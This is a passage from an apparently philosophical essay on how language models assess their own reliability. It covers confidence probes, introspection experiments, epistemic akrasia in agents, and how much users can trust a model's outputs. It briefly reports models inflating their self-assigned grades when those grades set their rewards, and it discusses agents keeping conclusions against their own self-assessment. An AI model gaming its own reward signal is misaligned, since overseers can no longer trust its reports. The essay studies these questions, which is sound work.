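Here *a* is the highest chance that a model changes its mind, *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as confidence rises, and *c* is the confidence at which the chance is half of *a*. With invented values of 0.8, −12 and 0.7, a model would change its mind 73% of the time at a confidence of 0.5, 40% of the time at 0.7, and 7% of the time at 0.9. In this formula, *c* is the threshold below which a model tends to change its mind, but the transition is gradual, as it was for declining. The later study of declining cites this experiment as evidence that confidence predicts changes of mind, but the evidence is correlational because the experiment did not manipulate confidence.

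Whether the model could see its first answer also affected the results, though this has nothing to do with reliability. In half of the conditions, the researchers replaced that answer in the conversation with "xx". Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in only 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer gave Gemma no new information about the city, so a model that weighed only the evidence should not have been more likely to keep it. A model that keeps an answer may therefore be doing so only because it can see that it gave that answer, rather than because it estimates its own reliability as high. The models also gave contrary advice more weight than supporting advice.

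### Is an unstated assessment inert?

When a model declines with a single digit, it can make its assessment and its decision in the same step. It is less obvious that an assessment made at one token can affect what the model writes many tokens later. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that it can't unless the model puts the assessment into words, which they call epistemic verbalization. Because a model chooses each new token based on the text so far, they consider an internal doubt "informationally inert" until the model writes something like "Wait, is that correct?"

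They are right that the text determines the internal states. Given the same weights and text, a model computes the same states, apart from tiny numerical differences, so software could delete the states and recompute them. Let *Z* be the internal assessment, *s* the text so far and *Y* the right answer. If the text determines *Z*, then *Z* carries no information about *Y* beyond what is in *s*, or *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *s*) = 0, and writing *Z* down can't release information that the text lacked. Kim and colleagues don't draw this consequence, and allow that *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *s*) may be greater than zero.

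But a state that the text determines can still affect what comes next. The numbers 17 and 24 determine their product, yet someone who has already worked out that it is 408 can use the result without multiplying again. A transformer can do something similar, because attention lets it use the states it computed at earlier tokens when it processes a new one.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, caught this happening in Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and the answer it had given, then asked for a confidence rating. A line break followed the answer, and the request for a rating came later. Attention only reaches backwards, so the model's state at the line break couldn't reflect the request. The researchers then intervened in several ways:

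- *Steering.* Pushing the state at the line break towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the later rating. The same push one token further on had no effect.
- *Restoring.* Replacing the answer's tokens with averages from other questions reduced the rating to the lowest class. Restoring only the original state at the line break brought part of the rating back.
- *Swapping.* Putting the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not have this effect.
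- *Blocking.* Cutting off attention between different tokens showed that the model gathered the information from the answer, stored it at the line break and retrieved it from there when it gave the rating.

So Gemma had formed an assessment before anyone asked for one, and that assessment affected later text without first appearing in words. This refutes the general claim that such assessments have no effect on what a model writes. But the later text was a confidence rating, so the experiment doesn't show that the assessment guides other decisions, such as whether to look something up.

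However, an assessment that forms near the last layer might really have no effect until the model puts it into words. At each layer, a token can draw on earlier tokens only as they stood at the layer below. Later tokens therefore can't read a state in the last layer, and only a few layers can use a state that forms just before it. If the model writes "I'm not sure", those words enter at the first layer, so every layer can use the doubt. Many layers could still use Gemma's stored assessment, since steering at the line break worked best at layers 21 to 25 of about 60.

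Kim and colleagues support their view with an experiment on wrong solutions to maths problems by two Qwen3 models. They cut each solution off partway and let the model continue, with or without an added phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." The phrases led to the right answer in around 15% of cases. When they cut the solutions off 90% of the way through and added nothing, the models hardly ever reached the right answer.

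Written doubt can clearly prompt a useful check. But the researchers wrote the doubt themselves, using the same words whatever the model's internal assessment was, so the words carried no information about that assessment. Every solution was also wrong, so doubt was always the right response. If some solutions had been correct, the same phrase might have led the model to replace them with wrong ones.

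The doubts that models raise unprompted are a better test. Kim and colleagues looked at four reasoning models that sometimes went back to correct a step although no error had come to light. On average, only 24% of these corrections came in solutions that had gone wrong. That is better than chance only if fewer than 24% of all solutions were wrong at that stage, because a model that wrote "wait" at random would match the overall error rate. They also found that 800 training examples were enough to instil the habit of voicing doubt or to suppress it, so "wait" may often be a habit of style rather than a report.

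### What stated confidence tracks

The most direct way to get a model to report its confidence is to ask for a number, but these numbers have often been poor. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the models of the time in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* and found that most ratings fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. They suspected that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the small model Gemma 3 4B, cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. It calls this a "readout failure", meaning that the model has the information but doesn't report it. That may be right, although the probes' labelled training examples could again account for part of the gap.

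The results for the four models that could decline to answer are more puzzling. The table compares the rescaled option probabilities from Phase 1 with the ratings the models gave in words. The AUROC columns show how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones. The pseudo-R² columns show how well each measure, together with controls such as difficulty, predicted whether a model declined to answer in Phase 2.

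| Model | AUROC, probability | AUROC, stated | Pseudo-R², probability | Pseudo-R², stated | Pseudo-R², both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Gemma's stated confidence was almost useless for telling whether its answers were right, but it predicted whether Gemma would decline to answer better than the option probabilities did. In all four models, the two measures together gave better predictions than either alone.

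This can happen because predicting what someone will do is a different task from predicting whether they are right. A nervous student might feel unsure about every chemistry question and skip most of them, even though she is as good at chemistry as at anything else. Her stated confidence would predict which questions she skips, but it would barely predict which ones she would get wrong.

At least in Gemma, the stated rating and the probability seem to reflect partly different things. Two imperfect measures of a single internal state could each help with prediction, just as two imprecise thermometers in the same room can each help to predict when someone will turn on the heating. But if the rating were just the less accurate measure of the same state, it should do worse than the probability at both tasks. Gemma's rating did worse at one and better at the other.

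Kumaran, Daw and colleagues suggest that the probability reflects the strength of the evidence for each option, while the rating reflects a separate evaluation of the finished answer. They add that this evaluation could help a model detect its own errors. The figures give little support to that, because the ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The rating may instead mostly reflect how ready the model is to commit to an answer. A low rating would then accurately indicate that the model is likely to decline to answer, but it would be weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

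Stated confidence was more informative in the trivia experiment with the line break. The same Gemma model's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, and its stored assessment explained a good deal of the variation in the ratings that token probabilities did not. The multiple-choice questions came from a difficult set about obscure facts and included plausible wrong options, which may have made the model's answers harder to judge.

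### Do models have special access to themselves?

Even an accurate rating might not come from introspection. Model D could rate itself unreliable on recent changes of capital, but an outsider could give it the same rating. Comsa and Shanahan's definition of introspection requires only that the reported state cause the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues, cited in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), think this is too weak. Their definition also requires privileged access, meaning that the model has a way of knowing about itself that others lack.

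The evidence for such access is mixed. Atkinson and colleagues describe work by Binder and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. If self-prediction used only general knowledge about how language models behave, the other models should have done just as well. Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models for judgements about language. A model's answers about itself matched its own behaviour better than another model's, but the similarity between models largely explained this advantage. Two models that learned from nearly the same text will tend to rate the same sentences as odd, so each can describe the other without access to its internal workings. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since training a model to predict itself might create an ability it would otherwise lack.

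In a more direct test, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal states and asked whether the model noticed anything. Hahami and colleagues used a similar method in 2026, as did Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who conclude that models can detect concepts that researchers planted earlier. An advantage of this method is that the experimenter knows what is in the state and the text gives no clue to it. But detecting a planted concept is different from reporting a reliability signal, and a model might be able to do the first without the second.

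### Used but not reportable

To show that a model uses information it cannot report, researchers would have to show both the use and the inability to report in the same model, for the same information. Atkinson and colleagues come closest, although their experiment is about preferences. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random weights for five features of a product. Prometheus, for example, might care a lot about a hotel's noise level and very little about its room size. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between pairs of products as each character would, without showing it the weights. In separate conversations, they then asked it how heavily it had weighed each feature. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't work out the answers from common sense.

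| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the weights behind its choices and the true weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between the weights behind its choices and the weights it reported | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Early in training, the model used the preferences well but could hardly report them. Later it could report them too, although nobody had trained it to.

Whether a model reports its preferences accurately seems to depend on where it stores them. The researchers compared 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, where only one model in each pair reported its preferences accurately. In both groups, the reports depended most on layer 38. The choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The inaccurate models may have stored their preferences in layers too late to be used in producing reports,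 a limit that also applies to assessments in layers near the output. Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

But "not reportable" is too strong even for the early version of the model, which could put the information into words somehow. In a single run, the researchers let the 32B model reason before it reported, and its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. It might have generated some hypothetical choices and inferred the weights from them. In that case the model would be more like a patient who works out his attitude from his own behaviour than one who recognises it, and Nagel would not count it.

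In a second example, from *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, a planted "pain" state changed what models wrote but not what they reported. Both cases show that what a language model uses can differ from what it reports. However, the researchers planted the state in both cases, and neither state was about reliability.

Separate experiments on Gemma 3 27B provide evidence about whether the model uses reliability information and whether it can report it. One steered a state just before the answer and measured how often Gemma declined to answer. The other steered a state just after the answer and measured Gemma's rating. A test of reportability would measure both outcomes under the same intervention. If the intervention changed how often Gemma declined but not its ratings, and the ratings still responded to other evidence, that would be half of the double dissociation that Agolli recommends.

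The existing results suggest that the information a model uses only partly overlaps with the information it reports. Gemma's state just before it answered explained 39% of the variation in its ratings and 58% of the variation in its option probabilities, and these explained portions were mostly separate. The ratings therefore seem to reflect only some of the information associated with declining. In all four models, the option probabilities predicted declining even after accounting for the rating, and they also predicted whether the answer was right better than the ratings did. They are the best candidate so far for reliability information that a model uses without fully reporting it.

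This is still weak evidence that the models *cannot* report it. Each model had to answer a single prompt with one of ten ratings, without reasoning first, and the 32B Qwen model's reports of its preferences were much better when it could reason before answering.

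## Which should govern when the stated verdict and the unstated signal conflict?

A model that uses a reliability signal it cannot report might reject an answer in its self-assessment even though the signal supports it. Agolli imagines an AI agent that examines a software library and concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually faulty, but has found no specific mistake. The warning is wrong this time, though the agent can't know that. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but still believes that the function is unsafe.

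Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that the belief isn't justified. The obvious remedy is to give up the conclusion. A developer could build in a rule, which Agolli calls the veto, that withdraws every conclusion the agent judges unjustified. The developer could instead reward the agent in training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, but then either could change to match the other.

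### Three views of a misleading warning

Philosophers have mostly discussed such conflicts in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes Aisha, who is flying a small plane and working out whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her instrument readings strongly support the conclusion that she does, and her calculation is correct. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her knowledge about the altitude is higher-order evidence about her calculation.

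Richard Feldman, David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz defend versions of the view that the warning *defeats* Aisha's justification, so she should lose confidence that she has enough fuel. Feldman distinguishes this from ordinary cases of losing a justification. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on a wall should stop believing that the wall is red, but can still think the earlier belief was reasonable. Aisha, however, has to doubt whether her instruments ever supported her conclusion. Many defenders of defeat add that she must set her calculation aside while she considers the warning. Otherwise she could use a form of bootstrapping, arguing that she got the right answer and must therefore be immune to hypoxia.

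Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, agrees that akrasia is always irrational but draws a different lesson. Suppose Aisha's situation requires her to believe she has enough fuel, and also permits her to believe that this belief is irrational. She would be akratic if she held both beliefs, and if she gave up the one about the fuel, she would lack a belief she is required to have. Either way she would be irrational, so her situation can't permit her to believe that her belief about the fuel is irrational. Titelbaum concludes that nobody can rationally be mistaken about what rationality requires. On this "right-reason" view, someone who has reasoned well should reject a misleading warning and keep her conclusion.

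A defender of defeat can accept each step of this argument and still deny that Aisha is required to believe she has enough fuel once she knows her altitude. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) argues against the conclusion, starting from the ordinary idea that a belief on any subject can be rational and still mistaken. The argument may also not apply to a model that cannot access its own signal, because Titelbaum assumes that people are aware of their own attitudes and the relevant features of their situation, and sets other cases aside.

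The third view is level-splitting, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson defend. They think Aisha can rationally believe both that she has enough fuel and that this belief is probably irrational, because she has good evidence for each. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* that defeat leads to a regress. Suppose people should follow the rule "Give up a belief if there is strong evidence that it came from faulty reasoning." Someone could have strong evidence that she was misapplying this rule, so she would need another rule for that situation, and then another. To stop the regress, a defender of defeat must accept some rule that people should follow even when they have evidence that they are misapplying it. But then it is unclear why Aisha's ordinary rules of calculation couldn't be such rules. Conee defends defeat in *Higher-Order Defeat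 and Withholding Judgment*, replying that one of Lasonen-Aarnio's supporting arguments relies on an assumption she can't justify.

Some defenders of defeat also allow exceptions to the ban on akrasia. Christensen, in *Epistemic Akrasia*, compares two people:

- Anya is a doctor who has been awake for 30 hours and has often miscalculated doses when tired. She admits that her confidence in a dose is probably irrational but stays confident.
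- Chitra's philosophy professors have persuaded her that only deductive reasoning is rational, although they admit that beliefs based on past experience are generally accurate. She is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, as sandwiches always have, and thinks this confidence is irrational.

Christensen thinks that Anya is irrational and Chitra is not. Anya's reason to doubt her reasoning is also a reason to doubt the dose, whereas Chitra has no reason to doubt the sandwich. The agent that examined the software library is like Anya, because faulty investigations often reach false conclusions. If the agent is right to keep its conclusion, the signal must offset that doubt, because nothing else could.

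### The case for heeding every warning

A defender of the veto doesn't have to settle this dispute. An agent that cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones must either heed them all or ignore them all. If nine in ten are accurate, heeding them all is the better policy, even though the agent will sometimes reject a good conclusion.

Lasonen-Aarnio accepts something close to this. She thinks a belief can remain rational despite a misleading warning, but people who ignore such warnings are open to criticism because ignoring them is a bad way to acquire knowledge. It would be better to heed only the accurate warnings, but in later work that Agolli quotes, she says such dispositions "are not normally humanly feasible". A person would need to be sensitive to an error she had failed to detect.

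Agolli thinks this could be false of a language model, even if it's true of people. The process that determines which conclusions to keep might respond to errors that the model's self-assessment can't detect. This sensitivity would only have to be good enough for the model to do better than it would by heeding every warning.

### A thousand warnings

Agolli shows how this could happen with an invented example. An agent reaches 1,000 conclusions and receives a warning about each. The warnings are accurate in 900 cases, where the reasoning is faulty, and misleading in the other 100, where it is sound. The agent also has a signal, which is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 faulty ones. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping a faulty one loses a point, and giving up either scores zero. For simplicity, all the sound conclusions are true and all the faulty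 ones are false.

| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Faulty conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heed every warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Ignore every warning | 100 | 900 | −800 |

Without the signal, the agent should heed every warning. With it, the agent does better by keeping 140 conclusions, of which 68% are sound.

But the signal has to be strong. If a proportion *π* of the conclusions are sound, and keeping a faulty one costs *w* for every point that a sound one earns, following the signal beats heeding every warning only when

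P(signal | sound) / P(signal | faulty) > *w*(1 − *π*) / *π*

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the faulty ones, so the left-hand side is 19. With 80% and 20% instead, the ratio would be only 4, and the agent would keep 80 sound conclusions and 180 faulty ones, for a score of −100.

A signal present in 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would have an AUROC of 0.80, about as high as many of the correctness probes. A graded signal with that AUROC could still be useful if the agent kept only the conclusions where the signal was strongest. For instance, keeping 20% of the sound conclusions and 1% of the faulty ones would score +11.

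GPT-4o's choices in the experiment on declining to answer fall far short of this. Assuming it would have done as well as before on the questions it declined, it answered about 47% of the questions it could get right and 37% of those it would get wrong, a ratio of about 1.3. If gains and losses were equal, a signal that weak would justify resisting warnings only if the warnings were right less than about 56% of the time. The comparison is loose because the experiment included no warnings and measured right answers rather than sound reasoning. Nobody has yet measured a signal for sound reasoning.

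### When the self-assessment overrules the agent

So far, the self-assessment has used only the reviewer's record, so it would reject all 1,000 conclusions. Agolli then adds separate information to the self-assessment, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed step. This result doesn't affect which conclusions the agent keeps.

| Signal | Check | Sound | Faulty | Agent | Self-assessment |
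|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The self-assessment can't use the signal, so it relies on the check alone. Among the 60 conclusions with a favourable check, 40 are sound, compared with 60 of the other 940. The self-assessment therefore approves the 60 and rejects the 940, which is correct for 920 of the 1,000 conclusions.

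The veto would change the outcome only in the second row, where the agent keeps 101 conclusions that its self-assessment rejects. Of these, 57 are sound and 44 are faulty. The veto would remove them all, reducing the agent's score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment does much worse here than overall because the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal is usually present when the reasoning was sound.

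The self-assessment is right 920 times, only 20 more than if it rejected everything. The signal discriminates better, with an AUROC of 0.95 against about 0.69 for the self-assessment. One could therefore object that the example shows only that a well-informed process should not yield to a poorly informed one. Agolli anticipates this objection and replies that a self-assessment's general reliability doesn't establish its reliability in the cases where it would overrule the agent.

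That reply holds even if the self-assessment is the better judge overall. Suppose the self-assessment and the signal disagree about 37 conclusions. The agent gives up 22 of these, which the self-assessment approves, correctly in 20 cases. The agent keeps the other 15, which the self-assessment rejects, correctly in only 5 cases. The self-assessment is therefore right in 25 of the 37 disagreements. But the veto affects only the 15 conclusions the agent keeps, and it would be a mistake in 10 of those.

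If keeping a faulty conclusion does more than 57/44, or about 1.3, times as much harm as keeping a sound one does good, the veto becomes the better rule for the 101 disputed conclusions. At a ratio of 1.5, keeping them would score 57 − 66 = −9. In this example, an agent whose mistakes are even moderately more harmful than its successes are helpful should therefore defer to the veto, unless it can check its conclusions first.

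### Checking instead of withdrawing

Agolli adds a second stage in which the agent reports its conclusions to other investigators. Reporting a sound conclusion earns another point and reporting a faulty one loses a point. The agent can give up 0.2 points to check whether its reasoning was sound before it reports, and withhold the conclusion if it was not.

| Conclusions the agent keeps | Sound | Faulty | Score if reported unchecked | Score if checked first |
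|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 | 37 | 30.2 |
| Self-assessment rejects | 57 | 44 | 13 | 36.8 |

The agent does best by reporting the 39 approved conclusions immediately and checking the 101 rejected ones. Including the 50 points for keeping the right conclusions, its score is then 123.8. If it ignored its self-assessment and reported all 140 unchecked, it would score 100. So the self-assessment is useful even though it shouldn't decide which conclusions the agent keeps.

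Agolli uses this to derive a principle called Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to examine the conclusion, but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. Before letting the self-assessment force a withdrawal, a developer needs evidence that doing so would help the agent tell sound reasoning from faulty reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The self-assessment can still have more authority over actions than over beliefs. For example, an agent might keep its belief that a function is unsafe but mark the finding as disputed, and wait for a check before disabling anything.

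### Why the conflict doesn't show which side to correct

Agolli also describes an auditing agent that finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. This conflict looks just like the one about the software library, but here the agent should give up its conclusion.

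Observing many such conflicts wouldn't help decide whether the verdict or the signal should govern. Two hypothetical agents each receive warnings about 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 are sound. Both agents keep 140, and both self-assessments reject everything. The agents differ only in how many of the conclusions they keep are sound: 95 for the well-informed agent and 45 for the poorly informed one. Agolli compares the effects of the veto and the "echo", a rule that makes the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps.

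| Agent | Score before | Score with veto | Correct self-assessments before | Correct self-assessments with echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed | +50 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Poorly informed | −50 | 0 | 900 | 850 |

The veto harms the well-informed agent and helps the other, while the echo does the reverse. A developer could not tell the agents apart just from how often each one's conclusions and self-assessments conflicted and how accurate the warnings were. The developer would also need to find out which of the disputed conclusions were sound.

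Training an agent to make its stated verdict and unstated signal agree is risky for the same reason, since both the veto and the echo produce perfect agreement. Agolli knows of no study that trains models this way, but cites related failures on each side. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models reviewing their own answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Africa and Ting (2025) found that when models' own grades determined their rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

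More conflict can even be a sign of improvement. If the auditing agent's self-assessment began to detect the problem with the identifiers, the agent would become less consistent until it learned to give up the conclusion.

### Does a better policy make the belief justified?

A defender of defeat can accept this arithmetic and still say that the agent's belief is unjustified. BonJour judged Norman's reliable hunches unjustified too, and the agent seems to be in a worse position than Norman because it has received a credible warning.

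It is also doubtful that the agent should believe the disputed conclusions outright, since only 57 of the 101 (56%) are sound. The scoring rule rewards keeping any conclusion with a better than even chance of being sound, but that is a low standard for belief. A security analyst who thought there was a 56% chance that a function was unsafe would hardly say "This function is unsafe" without qualification. Agolli concedes that 56% need not justify outright belief. The conclusions the agent keeps may therefore be closer to educated guesses, and a person isn't akratic if she guesses that a function is unsafe while judging that she isn't justified in believing it.

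Another objection concerns the agent's character. Lasonen-Aarnio has argued that someone who acts against her own judgement about what she ought to do shows a bad disposition, even if things turn out better, because she would have ignored that judgement just as readily if it had been correct. Agolli replies that this isn't true of the agent with the signal. Among the conclusions its self-assessment rejects, the agent keeps 95% of the sound ones and only 5% of the faulty ones. This answers the charge of stubbornness well, but it defends how the agent handles warnings in general and leaves open whether a particular belief is justified.

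Agolli thinks the answer depends partly on whether the agent possesses the signal as evidence. If the agent does, and the signal is strong enough to justify the conclusion despite the warning, the self-assessment is mistaken because it omits some of the agent's evidence. A defender of defeat could agree and say the agent should correct its self-assessment, without accepting that akrasia is ever rational. If the agent doesn't possess the signal as evidence, the example shows only that deferring has a drawback.

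Goldman's theory does not give a clear answer either. The agent used a more reliable process to select the conclusions it kept, since 68% of them are sound, compared with 10% of all the conclusions that received warnings. But Goldman's safeguard excludes a belief if another reliable process available to the believer would have led it to drop the belief. The agent would have dropped all 101 disputed conclusions if it had heeded its self-assessment. Whether heeding it counts as a reliable process depends on which cases one considers, which is the generality problem again. The self-assessment is right about 92% of all the conclusions but only 44% of the disputed ones.

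The argument therefore supports the claim that a signal the agent can't report could add warrant to the conclusions the agent keeps by making them more reliable, even when its self-assessment rejects them. But the argument doesn't establish that the signal gives the agent a reason of its own for a conclusion, or that the conclusion has enough warrant for anyone to assert it without checking it.

It also gives a developer little reason to leave an agent akratic. The developer can know that the agent should sometimes resist its self-assessment only if she has compared the agent's past conclusions with the facts. If she gave the agent the results, its self-assessment could reflect that the conclusions the agent keeps after a warning are usually sound. Even the disputed conclusions would then be rated slightly more likely to be sound than not, and the conflict would disappear. Agolli recommends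 this kind of repair, provided that the self-assessment keeps some checks of its own and can still conflict with the agent's conclusions.

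## What warrant does the user of an output have?

A developer who has compared a model's past answers with the facts can work out how far to trust its unstated reliability signal, but most users see only the text.

Suppose Leah and Omar each want to know when the Menai Suspension Bridge opened. Leah asks Model C, which answers only when its reliability signal is present. Omar asks Model B, which contains the same kind of signal but answers everything. Both users read "It opened in 1826." The signal was present when Model C answered but absent when Model B did. The figures from the 1,000-question example apply to both models, so 650 of the 700 answers with the signal would be right, but only 50 of the 300 without it. The bridge did open in 1826, so Model B's answer was right by luck.

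### Four positions

If Leah and Omar know only the answer, they have the same evidence, so on BonJour's view they are equally justified. Goldman would look at how they formed their beliefs. Leah trusted a source that is right 93% of the time, and Omar trusted one that is right 70% of the time, so Leah's belief seems to have more warrant. But the generality problem applies to users too. Suppose we describe both of them as "believing a chatbot", and the two models received the same 1,000 questions. Then 1,350 of the models' 1,700 answers would be right, or 79%, and Leah would have no advantage. At best, she is in the position of BonJour's Norman, who is a reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think he is.

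If Leah learns that 650 of Model C's 700 answers were right, she has her own reason to be 93% confident, as Norman's friend had after checking Norman's hunches. Omar has a reason to be 70% confident. Leah doesn't need to know about the signal that explains Model C's good record, because the record would support her belief equally well if Model C had looked the answers up.

Suppose Leah then learns that Model C answers only when its signal is present. This tells her little by itself, since a model that answered only questions with an even number of letters would be selective too. She needs to know how often the signal accompanies right and wrong answers. The ratio is

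(650/700) / (50/300) ≈ 5.6

If Model C had to answer everything, the odds of a right answer would be 700 to 300, or about 2.3. The fact that it answered multiplies these odds by 5.6, to 13, which is a probability of 93%, the same figure she already had from the track record. If she started from 93% and multiplied the odds by 5.6 again, she would get almost 99%, which would be a mistake because the record already includes the effect of the signal.

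Knowing about the signal helps her more with questions that the record doesn't cover. Suppose Model C would get only 20% of questions about minor footbridges right if it answered them all. The answers it does give would then have a 58% chance of being right. This assumes that the signal works as well for footbridges, and she has some reason to doubt that because many correctness probes transfer poorly. She can also interpret a refusal, since Model C would probably have answered that question wrong.

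Finally, suppose each user sees a probe reading beside the answer. If the probe is perfect, Omar learns that the signal was absent and should lower his confidence from 70% to 17%. Leah learns nothing new, because Model C never answers without the signal.

| What the reader knows | Leah's confidence (Model C) | Omar's confidence (Model B) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | No figure to go on | No figure to go on |
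| The model's track record | 93% | 70% |
| How the model decides whether to answer, and how well the signal works | 93% | 70% |
| A perfect probe reading as well | 93% | 17% |

A visible reading is therefore most useful when the model itself does not use the signal. In this case, the reading gives Omar good reason to doubt something true.

By then the reliability knowledge has been stated, and Omar's warrant depends on evidence about the probe. If the probe misreported the signal in a random 10% of cases, it would read "absent" for 110 right answers and 230 wrong ones, so he should be 32% confident in the answer instead of 17%. He also needs some reason to think that whoever tested the probe used questions like his and checked the answers independently. Otherwise he has to take the probe's reading on trust too.

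### Can stable answers take the place of a signal?

Omar could also test Model B by asking it more questions. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) build a theory of warrant around this idea in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*. They focus on recommendations that can't be checked against an answer key, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. They define a recommendation's warrant by the range of contexts in which it has support. If the original question is about managers, a question about HR managers is a refinement, and one about all employees is an extension.

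Nobody can observe support directly, so they test whether a model's recommendation stays the same.

| Category | Where the recommendation has support | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| No warrant | Not even in the original context | It reverses when the researchers repeat or reword the question |
| Conditional | In the original context, but not in every reasonable refinement | It passes those tests but reverses in a refinement |
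| Basic | In every reasonable refinement too, but not in every reasonable extension | It reverses only in an extension |
| Strong | In every reasonable refinement and extension | It never reverses |

Vardi and Sedoc wrote 100 questions with two options each. They put each question to seven models, repeated it ten times, reworded it in about four ways, and tried eight refinements and eight extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations received "no warrant" on 25 questions and "strong" on 36. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, the figures were 81 and 15.

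The researchers checked these categories by putting each question to about 21 people, expecting more agreement where warrant was stronger. The correlation was positive for all seven models, from 0.15 to 0.59, and statistically significant for six. They also used 40 questions whose categories experts had set or reviewed in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's results matched the intended category 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano's 30%. Random assignment would match 25%.

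The tests also detected instability that the models' stated confidence did not reflect. Asked whether it is better for an artist to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, two models reported 100% confidence in their choice, then reversed it when the researchers repeated and reworded the question. Conversely, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its recommendation passed every test.

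The categories are strict because a single reversal is enough to fail a test. A model that chose the same option 95% of the time would choose it ten times in a row only about 60% of the time, so an otherwise steady recommendation could easily be classed as "no warrant".

A more serious problem is that the tests measure constancy, although the definitions are about support. Vardi and Sedoc take their idea partly from philosophers who require that a belief could not easily have been false, but a model can repeat a false belief consistently. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably say so ten times in a row, however the question is worded and whoever asks. Vardi and Sedoc concede that a "stubborn" model could earn "strong" for everything, and they suggest screening models for stubbornness before using them.

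Agreement among people can't fully solve this problem, since many people also think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. People split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train is more energy efficient per person, yet the recommendations of two Claude models received a "strong" rating. The level of agreement among people can't show whether the models' answers were better informed or just inflexible.

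Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well different methods detect self-consistent errors on questions with known answers. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 further attempts. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four older models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
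|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other set | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |

The collapse in the top row follows almost from the definition. Self-consistent errors agree perfectly with themselves, while some right answers vary a little, so a method that rewards agreement can rank the errors higher. The probes also did worse on these errors but stayed well above chance. An internal reading can therefore tell a user something that repeating the question can't. (Rewording the question or changing its context might expose some of these errors, but Tan and colleagues did not try that.)

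They also found that varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that holds for newer models, repetition will miss a growing share of their errors.

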